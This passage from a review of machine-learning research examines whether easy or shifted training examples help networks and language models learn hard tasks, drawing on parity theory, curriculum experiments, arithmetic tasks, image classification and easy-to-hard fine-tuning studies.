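Easier inputs might also help only because the training method is poor, in which case a better method would make them unnecessary. Pérez-Guijarro therefore asks whether a mismatch can still help when the learner is the best efficient one for each training distribution. It can if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers widely believe that such functions exist, but no one has proved it.

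In one of the constructions, each possible rule has a number, and the labels of n special inputs give that number in binary. Training on those inputs identifies the rule, so the same training distribution works for the whole class, and the frequencies of inputs don't need to encode the rule. Uniformly random inputs almost never include a special one. For 50-bit inputs, the chance is about 4 in 10^14 per example. The rules are artificial, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural ones behave this way. Noisy parity is a natural candidate if it is as hard as cryptographers assume, although these proofs cover only labels without noise.

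With unlimited computing time, a moderate number of matched examples would be enough to learn any of these rules. The easier inputs therefore help by reducing the computation needed, unlike in the exam example.

### Shuffled together or easy first

Half-biased training data work without any planned order, whereas earlier theorems used a curriculum. Cornacchia and Mossel proved in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) that a network can learn a parity by training first on biased inputs and then on uniform ones. Their proof relies on a single, very large gradient step and doesn't compare the curriculum with the same data in random order.

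Abbe and colleagues made that comparison. In their dataset, a small share of the inputs are biased and the rest are uniform. Standard training draws every batch from the whole dataset, while the curriculum starts with batches of only biased inputs and then switches to the whole dataset. The curriculum helps because of the gap between the two correlations. With k = 6 and μ = 0.5, the gap is 0.023 in a batch of biased inputs. If only 1% of the batch is biased, averaging over the batch reduces the gap to 0.00023. Their analysis adds a little random noise to every gradient, which can hide a gap this small.

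They prove that if the biased share is around 1/d⁴, the curriculum learns the parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to d, while shuffled training needs at least about d² steps. The lower bound holds for parities of at least six bits and for networks of any depth whose size is roughly proportional to d. Its proof relies on the noise in the gradients, because no technique is available for proving such bounds for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

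For 50 bits, a share of 1/d⁴ is about one example in six million. A developer with so few easy examples would have reason to group them. But the network also processes far more easy examples under the curriculum, because the first phase uses only the biased inputs from a huge dataset. Shuffled training includes almost none in the same number of steps. The theorem compares the two methods on the same dataset but with different mixing fractions during training, so it doesn't show whether a curriculum would beat a fixed mixture with a larger share of biased inputs.

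Medvedev, Cornacchia and colleagues argue that the essential factor is the overall training distribution, not the order of the examples. With half of the inputs biased, shuffling only halves the gap, from 0.023 to about 0.012 in the example above. This makes learning somewhat less efficient, but the signal is still detectable.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove a similar result for a different task in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025). A transformer, the type of network behind language models, must apply a long chain of permutations, some given in the input and some hidden. A learner that makes a reasonable number of statistical queries needs a sample size exponential in the length of the chain if it sees only full-length chains. Gradient descent learns the task efficiently when the data also include shorter chains, whether training moves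 from shorter to longer chains or uses all lengths at once.

### Learning through internalization

A developer can also leave the inputs unchanged and make the answer easier to reach by including the intermediate steps. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study what happens when training later removes those steps. They use the term *internalization* when a model that needed many written steps learns to produce the same answer in far fewer, or immediately.

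For parity, the chain of thought lists partial products. With hidden positions 2, 5 and 7, the chain is x2, then x2 × x5, then x2 × x5 × x7. Training starts with the full chain and deletes one step at a time from the left. After the first deletion, the model must produce x2 × x5 directly. It has already learned to pick out x2, so it only has to find one more bit. Each later stage adds one more bit, so the model never has to find the whole hidden set at once.

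Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer learns the parity this way and eventually answers every possible input correctly without writing out any steps. The number of examples each stage needs grows roughly as d³. The proof relies on a fixed component that already computes whether a sum is odd or even, so the network only has to learn which bits to add.

Writing the chain of thought requires knowing the hidden bits. In this respect, the chain of thought resembles the training data that give away the answer, and Tsilivis and colleagues compare it to that version of the framework. This requirement is less of a problem for language models, since people or stronger models can often write worked solutions to problems that the model can't yet solve.

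The experiments used counters that wrap around. A counter of size 7 has states 0 to 6, each input moves it forward by some amount, and the model must give the final state after 15, 20 or 25 inputs. A run counted as a success if accuracy exceeded 95%. Models trained only on final states failed, while those trained with all intermediate states succeeded and also did well on sequences whose totals were unusually high or low. Gradually removing the intermediate states often produced models that answered directly and correctly on ordinary sequences, but these did much worse on unusual totals. Counters of prime size were harder to internalise, with sizes 11 and 13 causing more trouble than 14, 15 and 16.

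Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the loss of OOD accuracy comes from how a shallow network combines many inputs at once. With written steps, the model adds only two small numbers at a time. Without them, it may have to work out the remainder of a large sum. If 25 inputs are each 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, about 95% of the totals lie between 17 and 33, so a network can learn the correct remainders in that range and still fail on a total of 45.

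Here, too, a fixed mixture could replace the curriculum. In one experiment, a two-layer network had to learn a 12-bit parity from 25 input bits with 10% label noise, and was given the parity's partial products as hints. Training without hints failed, but removing the hints stage by stage worked, and so did shuffling all the stages together. For the counters, the researchers mixed equal shares of chains of thought of every length, from none to complete, and told the model how long its answer should be. The model could then answer directly or write out every step. When it wrote out every step, it recovered better out-of-distribution accuracy, which the curriculum-trained model did not. The mixture had kept the long solutions in the training data to the end, while the curriculum had phased them out.

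### A shift that only does harm

*Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (Yin, Banerjee and Singh, 2025) reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. It also studies parity with uniform inputs as the target. In some training examples, the hidden bits are all +1 or all −1 while the other bits remain random, which makes the hidden bits stand out. Without a chain of thought, a one-layer transformer can learn the parity from such data in a single gradient step, using slightly more than d² examples.

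With a chain of thought, the same shift always hurts, and the harm grows with the shift. The chain multiplies the hidden bits in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs until one number remains. To learn a step such as x2 × x5, the model has to discover which two bits to multiply. But if all hidden bits are equal, every pair has the product +1, so the model can't tell from these examples which pair is correct. A model that chooses wrongly will multiply some bits twice and leave others out. If all training examples have this form, learning fails completely.

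In experiments with 64 hidden bits out of 128, the test loss was generally lowest with no shift, except in one setting where 40% of the labels for the first two steps were wrong. In theory, flipping half the labels of a single step is enough to make training fail, even though with 64 hidden bits that is only 0.8% of all step labels.

Whether the original data were hard to learn from explains much of the disagreement. When the data contain only final answers, uniform inputs give gradient descent almost no signal, so a shift that exposes the hidden bits removes the main obstacle. Uniform inputs already work if every step is written out, and the shift can then blur the distinctions that the steps depend on.

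The type of shift matters too. Yin and colleagues make the hidden bits identical, while Medvedev and colleagues bias all bits independently. With independent bits and μ = 0.5, the product x2 × x5 always matches its own step, but its average product with a step that uses another pair is at most 0.25, so the correct pair would still stand out. Yin and colleagues note that they examined only one way of breaking the parity into steps, and that others might respond differently. In *Shift is Good*, short examples helped a model that learned from worked steps because they gave it practice on rare skills.

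### From parity to language models

Medvedev and colleagues base their view that the main benefit is computational on a general argument about deep learning. In principle, large networks can learn from roughly as many examples as they have parameters, but in the worst cases the computation is provably too hard, so successful training must depend on data that avoid those cases. However, their experiments involve only small networks and artificial rules.

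Parity is unusually well suited to easy examples because the biased and uniform inputs follow exactly the same rule, so whatever the network learns on one applies fully to the other. School exercises and competition problems share some methods, but a shortcut that works on an exercise may fail on a harder problem. The designers of the parity mixture also knew that the rule was a parity and could calculate a suitable bias, whereas a developer has no such formula for competition mathematics.

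The parity experiments also differ from fine-tuning in that their networks began with random weights and trained on tens of millions of examples. A language model starts fine-tuning with knowledge of algebra and may train on only 10,000 problems. If it already solves some of the hard ones, it has probably learned much of what easy examples would teach. Replacing hard problems with easy ones would then have the drawback described by the allocation formula without this benefit.

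Worked solutions similarly weaken the case for easy examples, since intermediate steps made parity learnable on uniform inputs. The parity argument therefore applies less readily to SFT on complete solutions than to training on final answers alone, where a hard problem may give the model nothing to learn from.

The theory is incomplete even for simple rules. Given suitable training data, a specialised algorithm can efficiently learn small decision trees, which classify an input through a short series of yes-or-no questions. It is not yet known whether gradient descent on an ordinary network can learn them from such data.

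## Experiments with small networks on generated tasks

If a program generates the training problems, a researcher can set the difficulty of each one exactly. Training a small network from random weights also rules out help from earlier training. Early experiments of this kind focused on the order of examples, while later ones kept easy examples in the data throughout training.

### The start of curriculum learning

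In 1993, Jeffrey Elman trained a network on a simple grammar and concluded that it needed to start small and expand as it learned. Rohde and Plaut disputed this in 1999. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gave the approach its present name. In one of its experiments, a network with three hidden layers had to classify generated 32×32-pixel images as rectangles, ellipses or triangles. The easy images showed only squares, circles and equilateral triangles.

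The curriculum started with 10,000 easy images and then switched to 10,000 images of the target kind. Error on target images was lowest when the switch came after 128 of the 256 passes through the data, the latest switch point tested. Training only on easy images gave poor results.

Because the curriculum network had seen twice as many different images as a network trained only on target images, Bengio and colleagues trained another network on the easy and target images together. This network did significantly worse than the best curriculum, and about as well as a curriculum that switched to the target images after only 16 passes. In this case, training on the easy images first worked better than mixing them in.

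Their other experiments showed smaller gains. One network learned to rank candidates for the next word in Wikipedia text, starting with passages that used only the 5,000 most common words and working up to 20,000. The average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it.

A test with a simple linear classifier used 50 training points in no set order. A point was easy if it fell on the correct side of the best possible boundary between the two classes. Training only on easy points gave an error of 16.3%, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training. The hard points were misleading, so leaving them out removed noise.

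### Why a strict order can fail

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a network to read a short Python program one character at a time and write the number it would print. They controlled difficulty through the number of digits in the program's integers and the number of operations nested inside each other. They compared four training strategies:

- No curriculum: every program has the full target difficulty.
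- Strict order: training starts with one-digit numbers and a single operation, and difficulty rises a step whenever progress stops.
- Random mix: each program gets a random number of digits and a random level of nesting, up to the target.
- Combination: some programs come from the strict order and the rest from the random mix.

Strict order sometimes did worse than no curriculum. Combining strict order with the random mix did better than both in every setting. In a separate task, where the network had to memorise and repeat up to 65 digits, the random mix and the combination always beat strict order and no curriculum, but the combination did not always beat the random mix.

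Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that strict order fails because of how the network uses its memory. The network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a fixed-size memory from one character to the next. To add two five-digit numbers, it has to store at least five digits before it can start answering. If it has been trained only on five-digit numbers, leaving memory free has brought no benefit, so it may spread those digits across all of it. To handle six-digit numbers, it then has to reorganise all its memory, which may be harder than learning to store six digits from the start. A random mix avoids this because it includes some long numbers from the beginning. These need not be common. When the target is six digits and three levels of nesting, only one program in 18 has full difficulty.

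The combined curriculum is best known for reaching 99% accuracy on adding two nine-digit numbers. This is per-character accuracy, measured by giving the network the correct earlier digits before it predicted each new one. If errors were independent, the network would get about 90% of ten-digit answers fully right. Programs were harder. For one that computed 5997 − 738, which is 5259, the network trained without a curriculum answered 5101 and the one trained with the combined curriculum answered 5229.

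### More small numbers for the greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers is the largest number that divides both. For example, the GCD of 8 and 12 is 4. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the GCD of two numbers up to a million, given as sequences of digits.

Charton trained some networks on uniformly drawn numbers, 90% of which are above 100,000, so pairs like 6 and 9 almost never appeared. Other networks trained on numbers from a log-uniform distribution, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. Both numbers were below 100 in 11% of those training pairs. All test pairs came from the uniform distribution.

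With numbers in base 10, accuracy was 84.7% without the shift and 97.6% with it. The gain is larger than it looks, because a network that always answers 1 would be right on the roughly 61% of uniform pairs whose GCD is 1. Charton therefore used a second test set, in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common, and counted how many of these values each network could recognise. With the shift, the count rose from 13 to 48.

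The 13 values are all products of 2s and 5s, which a network can detect from the last digits of the two numbers. When the GCD was 15, the network answered 5, the largest divisor it could recognise. With more small numbers in training, it also learned 3, 7 and 11. The benefit was greatest in bases where the last digits give little information about divisors. In base 31, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 97.2%.

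Charton suggests that the network memorises small cases, much as children memorise multiplication tables, and that memorising them helps it learn larger ones. The shift didn't change how often each GCD appeared, so the gain didn't come from extra training examples with rare answers.

Charton tested that kind of practice separately by also making large GCDs more common in training. In base 10, the number of recognised GCDs rose again, from 48 to 65, but accuracy on uniform pairs fell from 97.6% to 94.3%. In base 2, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 16.5%, because training no longer included enough pairs with a GCD of 1 for the network to learn that answer. Consistent with the allocation formula, giving rare answers more training helps when they are common in the test and can lower accuracy when they are not.

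### Sparse sums for modular addition

In modular addition, the total goes back to 0 whenever it reaches a number q, like the hours on a clock. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add a list of numbers this way, because some attacks on encryption depend on modular addition. With 16 random numbers and q = 257, the total passes 257 about eight times on average. Replacing some of the numbers with zeros makes the problem easier, but uniformly sampled data contain few such *sparse* sums, because 94% of random lists of 16 have no zeros.

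The best training mixture included lists with every possible number of nonzero entries, but lists with more nonzero entries were more common. For lists of 16, about 15% had no added zeros and 4% had only one nonzero entry. The paper's formula reverses these weights, which contradicts its description. In a second mixture, every number of nonzero entries was equally common.

The test used 100,000 uniform lists. An answer counted as correct if it differed from the right number by at most 0.5% of q, which for q = 257 means being off by at most 1. Random guessing achieves this about 1.2% of the time.

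| Numbers to add | Uniform lists only | Mixture favouring fuller lists | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.2% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 32 | 1.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| 128 | 1.3% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

Networks trained on the target distribution did no better than guessing after 100 million training examples, while networks with the same architecture learned the task almost perfectly from a mixture. Saxena and colleagues also changed the loss function, but with 16 numbers the mixture worked just as well with the standard loss, so that change doesn't explain the gain.

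A network learning to add 64 numbers became accurate on sparse lists first and on fuller lists later. Filling the lists with a fixed number other than zero, such as 160, worked about as well. This makes sense because repeated copies of a known number add a predictable amount, so the network still has only a few varying numbers to add.

The researchers also compared the mixture with a curriculum that began with sparse lists and then used the whole dataset. They tried many versions of the curriculum and reported the best. For 16 numbers modulo 257, both methods reached 99.7%. For 128 numbers, the mixture averaged 95.8% over eight runs, while the curriculum averaged 85.1% and varied much more between runs. With a curriculum, one must choose when to switch and how to adjust the training settings, and a poor choice can cancel the benefit of the easy examples.

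### A few long examples among many short ones

Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, started with easy data and added as few hard examples as possible. They trained transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three digits, then tested them on longer first numbers. Accuracy was close to 100% when the first number had five digits but zero when it had seven, because the networks had learned a procedure that worked only for the lengths in their training data.

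The researchers then replaced 50 of the 5,000 first numbers in the training set with 35-digit numbers, a method they call *train set priming*. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on 35-digit numbers and stayed there on five-digit ones. The usual alternative, training on short numbers and then fine-tuning on long ones, required 1,000 long numbers, and the network lost the ability to multiply short ones.

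The network practiced on far more than 50 long multiplications, because only the long numbers were fixed and the program chose a new second number each time. Over 1,500 passes, the network worked through 75,000 long multiplications, though these made up only 1% of its training.

Fewer than 25 long numbers had no useful effect. The amount needed grew slowly with the size of the training set, from 30 long numbers in a set of 1,000 to 100 in a set of 100,000. But the benefit didn't extend to other lengths. Networks primed with 35-digit numbers could not multiply 20-digit ones, and networks primed with even lengths failed on odd lengths. To cover every length from 6 to 35, Jelassi and colleagues used 500 long numbers of various lengths, or 10% of the training set.

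These results show that a network may need few hard examples once it has plenty of easy ones. Determining whether the easy examples were better than hard ones would have been would require a comparison with a network trained from the start on 5,000 long numbers.

For addition, networks needed no long training examples to reach 98.3% accuracy on 15-digit sums. They were trained on sums of up to five digits, with a suitable encoding of each digit's position. Accuracy fell to about 20% on 20-digit sums.

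### Standard image tasks

Results for easy examples are much less favourable in image classification. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 networks on four sets of photographs. They ranked the images by how reliably other networks classified them without having trained on them. Each network started with the easiest images, the hardest images or a random selection, and received the rest according to one of 180 schedules.

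The best of 180 schedules may look good by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore ran ordinary training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three, and used the group with the best average as the baseline. No order or schedule was significantly better than this baseline. Easy-first, hard-first and random orders all performed about equally well.

One reason may be that networks already learn easy images before hard ones when trained without a schedule. Networks of similar design learned the images in much the same order even when the data were shuffled, and easy images were available to them from the start.

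Curricula helped when training was very short. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, training on easy images first gave no benefit in runs of 17,600 steps. It improved accuracy in runs of 1,760 steps, and more so in runs of 352, which is about one pass through the data. In the shortest runs, starting with a small random subset also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from repeating a smaller set of images.

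Curricula also helped when the researchers gave between 20% and 80% of the images random labels. Wrongly labelled images look hard, because a network trained on other data predicts a different label. At noise levels of 20% and 60%, the best schedules left out all the mislabelled images. As in the 2009 experiment with the linear classifier, the easy examples helped because their labels were correct.

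Two other studies suggest that image datasets often contain more easy examples than training requires. In *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, Kishida and Nakayama (2019) measured how well networks classified each image early in training, then removed images from the dataset. Removing hard images reduced accuracy more than removing easy ones. Easy images tended to look alike, so the remaining ones could often substitute for the ones removed.

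However, accuracy fell sharply when too many easy images were removed, because the test contained many images of the same common types. The best method removed 10% of the dataset at a time and measured difficulty again after each round. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs, removing 30% this way gave accuracy about 1.1 percentage points higher than removing 30% at random. Kishida and Nakayama estimate that this is equivalent to having about 100,000 extra images.

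*Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) instead shifted the training data towards harder images. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple features first and rely on them. If 90% of the images in a category share an obvious feature and the rest can only be recognised by a subtler one, the network learns the obvious feature quickly. It fits the remaining images late in training, when it may memorise them instead of learning the subtler feature.

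To counter this, the researchers trained a network briefly, separated the images it was learning quickly from the others, duplicated the slower group once and restarted training. On CIFAR-10, the slower group was about 30% of the images, so duplication raised its share to about 46%. Test error on the original distribution fell on all five datasets. Duplicating random images helped much less, so longer training does not explain the gain.

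This result doesn't necessarily contradict those on modular addition, because the starting datasets were very different. Networks easily learn the many easy examples in ordinary image datasets, but they lack practice on subtler features. In the modular addition experiments, the networks learned nothing from uniform lists of numbers, which contain almost no easy examples.

### Which tasks gain

Saxena and colleagues also tested their mixtures on several other tasks, using a different type of transformer and a tenth as many training examples as for modular addition. The networks trained on either only full-length problems or problems of every length, and the test always used full-length problems. *Associative recall* means finding the value paired with a given key in a list.

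| Task | Full length | Full-length problems only | Mixture favouring longer problems | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copying | 256 | 81.4% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| Associative recall | 64 | 1.8% | 100% | 1.8% |
| Parity | 32 | 50.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | 128 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 50.2% |

Adding easier problems helped most where training on hard problems alone left accuracy at the level of guessing (about 1.6% for associative recall with 64 pairs and 50% for parity). Training on hard problems alone was enough for copying 32 items, and adding easier ones improved accuracy moderately for copying 256. Parity here depends on every input bit, so there are no hidden positions to find as there are in the theoretical examples, but shorter problems still helped the network learn the rule.

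The proportion of hard examples mattered more as problems became longer. When each length had an equal share of the training problems for 128-bit parity, 0.8% were full length and the network failed. About 4.7% were full length in the mixture that succeeded. Jelassi and colleagues needed only 1% for multiplication, so the minimum share depends on the task and the network.

Easy examples also need to be rare in the target distribution. Sparse lists and pairs of small numbers hardly ever occur in uniform data, so adding them gave the networks examples they would otherwise rarely see. Easy photographs were already common, so adding more helped only when training was too short to learn much else or when the hard examples had wrong labels.

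The easy and hard problems in the successful arithmetic experiments followed the same rule, as in the theory on parity, but sharing a rule was not always enough. When the network had to multiply 16 numbers modulo q, the mixture gave 98% accuracy for q = 257 but only 3% for q = 3,329, where guessing would give about 2%. The network has to be able to learn the easy problems, and even a short list of numbers may be too hard if each multiplication is difficult.

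## Fine-tuning language models on easy data and testing on hard data

Most studies of easy data in supervised fine-tuning train one model only on easy problems and another on hard or unfiltered ones, then compare the two on hard problems. They don't mix the easy data with hard data, but their results show how much a language model learns about hard problems from easy examples, which limits what a mixture can gain through transfer. If a model learns as much from easy examples as from hard ones, a developer can substitute one for the other, and benefits from using easy ones mainly when they are cheaper or more accurate. If easy examples don't help on hard problems, they just use up the budget. The limit is approximate because adding a few hard examples can change the result, as it did for the fluid-flow networks.

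### How much of the gap easy data closes

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used four sets of questions: school science (ARC), high-school and college science and maths (part of MMLU), trivia that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA), and school maths word problems (GSM8K). Most of their results come from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions. They repeated some experiments with smaller Llama models, Qwen and Mixtral.

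They separated easy from hard questions in seven ways: by school grade, expert rating, type of thinking required, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and how uncertain smaller language models were about the answer. No dataset had all seven measures. Their main result is a ratio of accuracies on hard questions:

share of the gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

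Suppose a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly without training, 57% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones. Training on easy questions adds 7 points, which is 70% of the 10 points that training on hard ones adds.

| Dataset | Easy | Hard | Share recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | ±10 points |
| MMLU | High school | College | 97% | ±59 points |
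| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% | ±93 points |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | ±60 points |

Only the ARC figure is precise. The interval for StrategyQA runs from below zero to well above 100%, so easy examples may have taught the model nothing about hard questions. StrategyQA had only 427 hard test questions and GSM8K had 333, and the ratio becomes unstable when training on hard data itself improves accuracy only slightly.

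The "training" in the table meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Hase and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 160 examples. Easy data again recovered at least 70% of the gap on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but did worse on GSM8K.

Ten solved questions are too few to teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples instead draw out knowledge the model already has, and that easy examples do this about as well as hard ones. The effect can be large, as when eight examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy on GSM8K from 4.8% to 56.2%. If a model already has the necessary skills, easy examples are therefore worth mixing in only if they have some other advantage over hard ones.

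Transfer weakened when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On a test of college-level questions, training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%.

### When hard labels cost more or contain more errors

Easy data can be cheaper to label than hard data, and its labels can be more accurate. Hase and colleagues tested both advantages with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal representations of a model whose weights stay fixed.

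In the cost experiment, a hard example was assumed to cost twice as much to label as an easy one, so the price of 20 hard examples buys 40 easy ones. Probes were trained on 10 to 320 examples. For the same money, training on easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not.

The error experiment compared equal numbers of easy and hard examples, with the hard labels assumed to be wrong twice as often. On the MMLU questions, training on easy data gave better results than training on hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Error rates like these are plausible for specialist subjects. The paper cites estimates that experts answer about 90% of MMLU questions correctly, but at most 72% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems.

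The cost ratio has weaker support. Hase and colleagues point out that their MMLU data contain 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college ones, but these counts don't measure what the questions cost to label. The advantage of easy data also disappears if a developer can get correct hard answers cheaply, for example by running a program that computes them. As with mislabelled photographs, easy examples give better results here because more of their labels are correct.

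### Judging solutions and writing them

Multiple-choice questions and short word problems may be unusually favourable to easy data. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used the MATH benchmark of competition problems, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They fine-tuned Llemma, a language model specialised in mathematics, on solutions to either all levels or only the easy ones. The solutions came from two collections written by stronger models. The test had 500 problems from all five levels:

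| Model size | Source of solutions | Trained on all levels | Trained on levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | PRM800K | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| 34 billion | PRM800K | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| 7 billion | MetaMath | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| 34 billion | MetaMath | 35.4% | 32.2% |

Leaving out the hard levels lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.2 points, although those levels make up about 55% of MATH. More surprisingly, when the smaller model was trained on MetaMath solutions, a version trained only on easy levels solved 14.9% of the hard problems, while the version trained on all levels solved 13.7%. The all-levels version did better on the easy problems, solving 51.7% against 44.1%. The difference on hard problems is only about three of the roughly 260 in the test, so it doesn't show that easy data are better. But it gives no sign that training on the hard solutions helped this model solve hard problems.

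Sun and colleagues expected training on easy data to transfer better to judging solutions than to writing them, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. They trained reward models, which score another model's solutions, on easy problems only. That other model then attempted each problem many times. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, while weighted voting counts each solution in proportion to its reward-model score. Weighted voting did better, and by a larger margin on the harder levels.

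They found a similar benefit in programming. Code Llama, trained only on introductory problems, passed an average of 14.5% of the tests on harder, interview-level problems when it generated one program per problem. When a reward model trained on the same easy problems chose the best of 16 programs, the average rose to 25.8%. A Code Llama trained on problems of all levels passed 19.9%, but it generated only one program per problem, so the comparison doesn't show that the easy training data were better.

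The reward models can also provide the reward in RL, which lets a developer train on hard problems that have no known answers. The 7-billion-parameter solver trained this way reached 34.0% on the full MATH test, although all its human supervision came from easy problems. The best earlier RL result, with training on all levels, was 33.0%. Most of the improvement over the same solver before RL was on the easy levels, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On the hard levels, it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%. Including hard problems lowered overall accuracy from 34.0% to 29.2% with a different RL method, which trains on pairs of better and worse solutions.

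### Transfer across finer levels of difficulty

Measuring how quickly transfer fades requires more than two difficulty levels. In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) gave each problem a numerical difficulty based on how often people or language models solved it. They divided the training problems into seven levels, then fine-tuned one model on each level and another on a random sample of the same size. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on competition maths and GSM8K, and a small GPT-2 model, already trained on chess games, on chess puzzles.

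Models generally did best on problems close in difficulty to their training data. On both maths datasets, training on the harder levels gave much worse results than training on the random mixture. In chess, transfer extended across a wider range of difficulty. The maths result favours mixing over training only on the hardest problems, but Ding and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and each dataset had only one random sample for comparison. The competition solutions also averaged 31 tokens, which leaves little room for worked steps, and a model may learn very little from a hard problem paired with only its answer.

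Kordi and colleagues ran the most detailed test, using the ten difficulty groups from their Rasch analysis of thousands of language models. For each of six datasets, they fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. The models were from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning.

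Transfer was strongest between neighbouring difficulty groups and weakened as the gap grew. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, did well on the next few groups but much worse from the sixth group upwards. When the gap was large enough, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. Training on the hardest puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, likewise made the model worse at easy ones. Results also varied between datasets. Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy on ARC, and on GSM8K, transfer was moderate for Qwen models but almost zero for Llama models.

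Human measures of difficulty matched these groups loosely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the highest rank correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. In MATH, the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08. The hardest tenth of ARC included a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, while the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro included a college-level question about classifying an enzyme. Wrong labels don't explain the mismatch, since the researchers found only five mislabelled questions in the hardest tenth of GSM8K, less than 4% of the group.

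This suggests one reason for the high figures in Hase and colleagues. If school grade is a poor predictor of which questions are hard for language models, a set of third- to fifth-grade questions will include many that are hard for the model, so an "easy" training set of this kind is already a mixture of easy and hard examples. Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier studies may have overestimated transfer for this reason, and also because those studies compared only two or three broad levels of difficulty.

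Human ratings can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found good transfer when they sorted questions by the uncertainty of smaller language models. The two studies also started from different models. A base model may gain a lot from seeing a few questions answered in the right way, whatever their difficulty. The models Kordi and colleagues used had already learned to follow instructions, so fine-tuning had less knowledge left to draw out and could more easily make them worse.

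The studies also measure different things. Kordi and colleagues never tested a model on the group it had trained on, since the questions would have been the same. They therefore didn't measure exactly how much training on hard data helps on hard questions, and their results can't be converted into a share of the gap recovered. On ARC, for example, easy data and data close to the test questions in difficulty both added almost nothing.

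Their MATH problems all came from level 5, so even the easiest group would count as hard in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions also made every model worse, so the source of a solution can evidently matter as much as the problem's difficulty. The researchers replaced those solutions where possible with correct ones written by Qwen or Llama models.

Both studies found weaker transfer when the difficulty gap between training and test data was larger. This is a reason to choose examples for a mixture that are slightly easier than the target problems, rather than the easiest ones, with difficulty measured on the model itself. Neither study directly tested mixtures of difficulty levels.

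### What easy examples leave undecided

Easy examples can fail to transfer even when a model learns them perfectly, because more than one behaviour fits them. Naik, Baghel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *MetaLint* using code linting, which is checking code for violations of good practice. Their easy rules were ones an existing program can check, which gave them about 53,000 labelled Python examples. The hard test had 536 examples covering 15 practices that depend on context. For example, code that needs secure random values shouldn't use an insecure function to get them. Each prompt described the rule to check and gave examples of it.

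Training had two stages. Supervised fine-tuning came first. In the second stage, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, the checking program's results determined their scores, and training made the better answers more likely than the worse ones. The score below is the F-score, which is high only if the model finds most violations and raises few false alarms:

| Qwen3-4B, without chain of thought | Easy rules seen in training | Hard rules |
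|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.7% | 25.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.8% | 13.8% |
| After both stages | 83.4% | 70.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning on easy rules nearly halved the score on hard ones. Naik and colleagues say this happened because the model memorised the rules in its training data and learned to recognise them instead of applying whichever rule the prompt described. The large gain on hard rules came entirely from the second stage.

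They then repeated the training on the same roughly 50,000 pieces of code, but replaced each rule with a general request to find quality problems. The score on hard rules was 0.00%. Part of this drop is due to the scoring, which counted only violations of the rule being tested, and a model that has never seen the rule has little chance of reporting them. Still, the experiment shows that the easy and hard examples shared the skill of applying a written rule. The model could carry this skill over to hard rules, but couldn't use it without the rule in the prompt.

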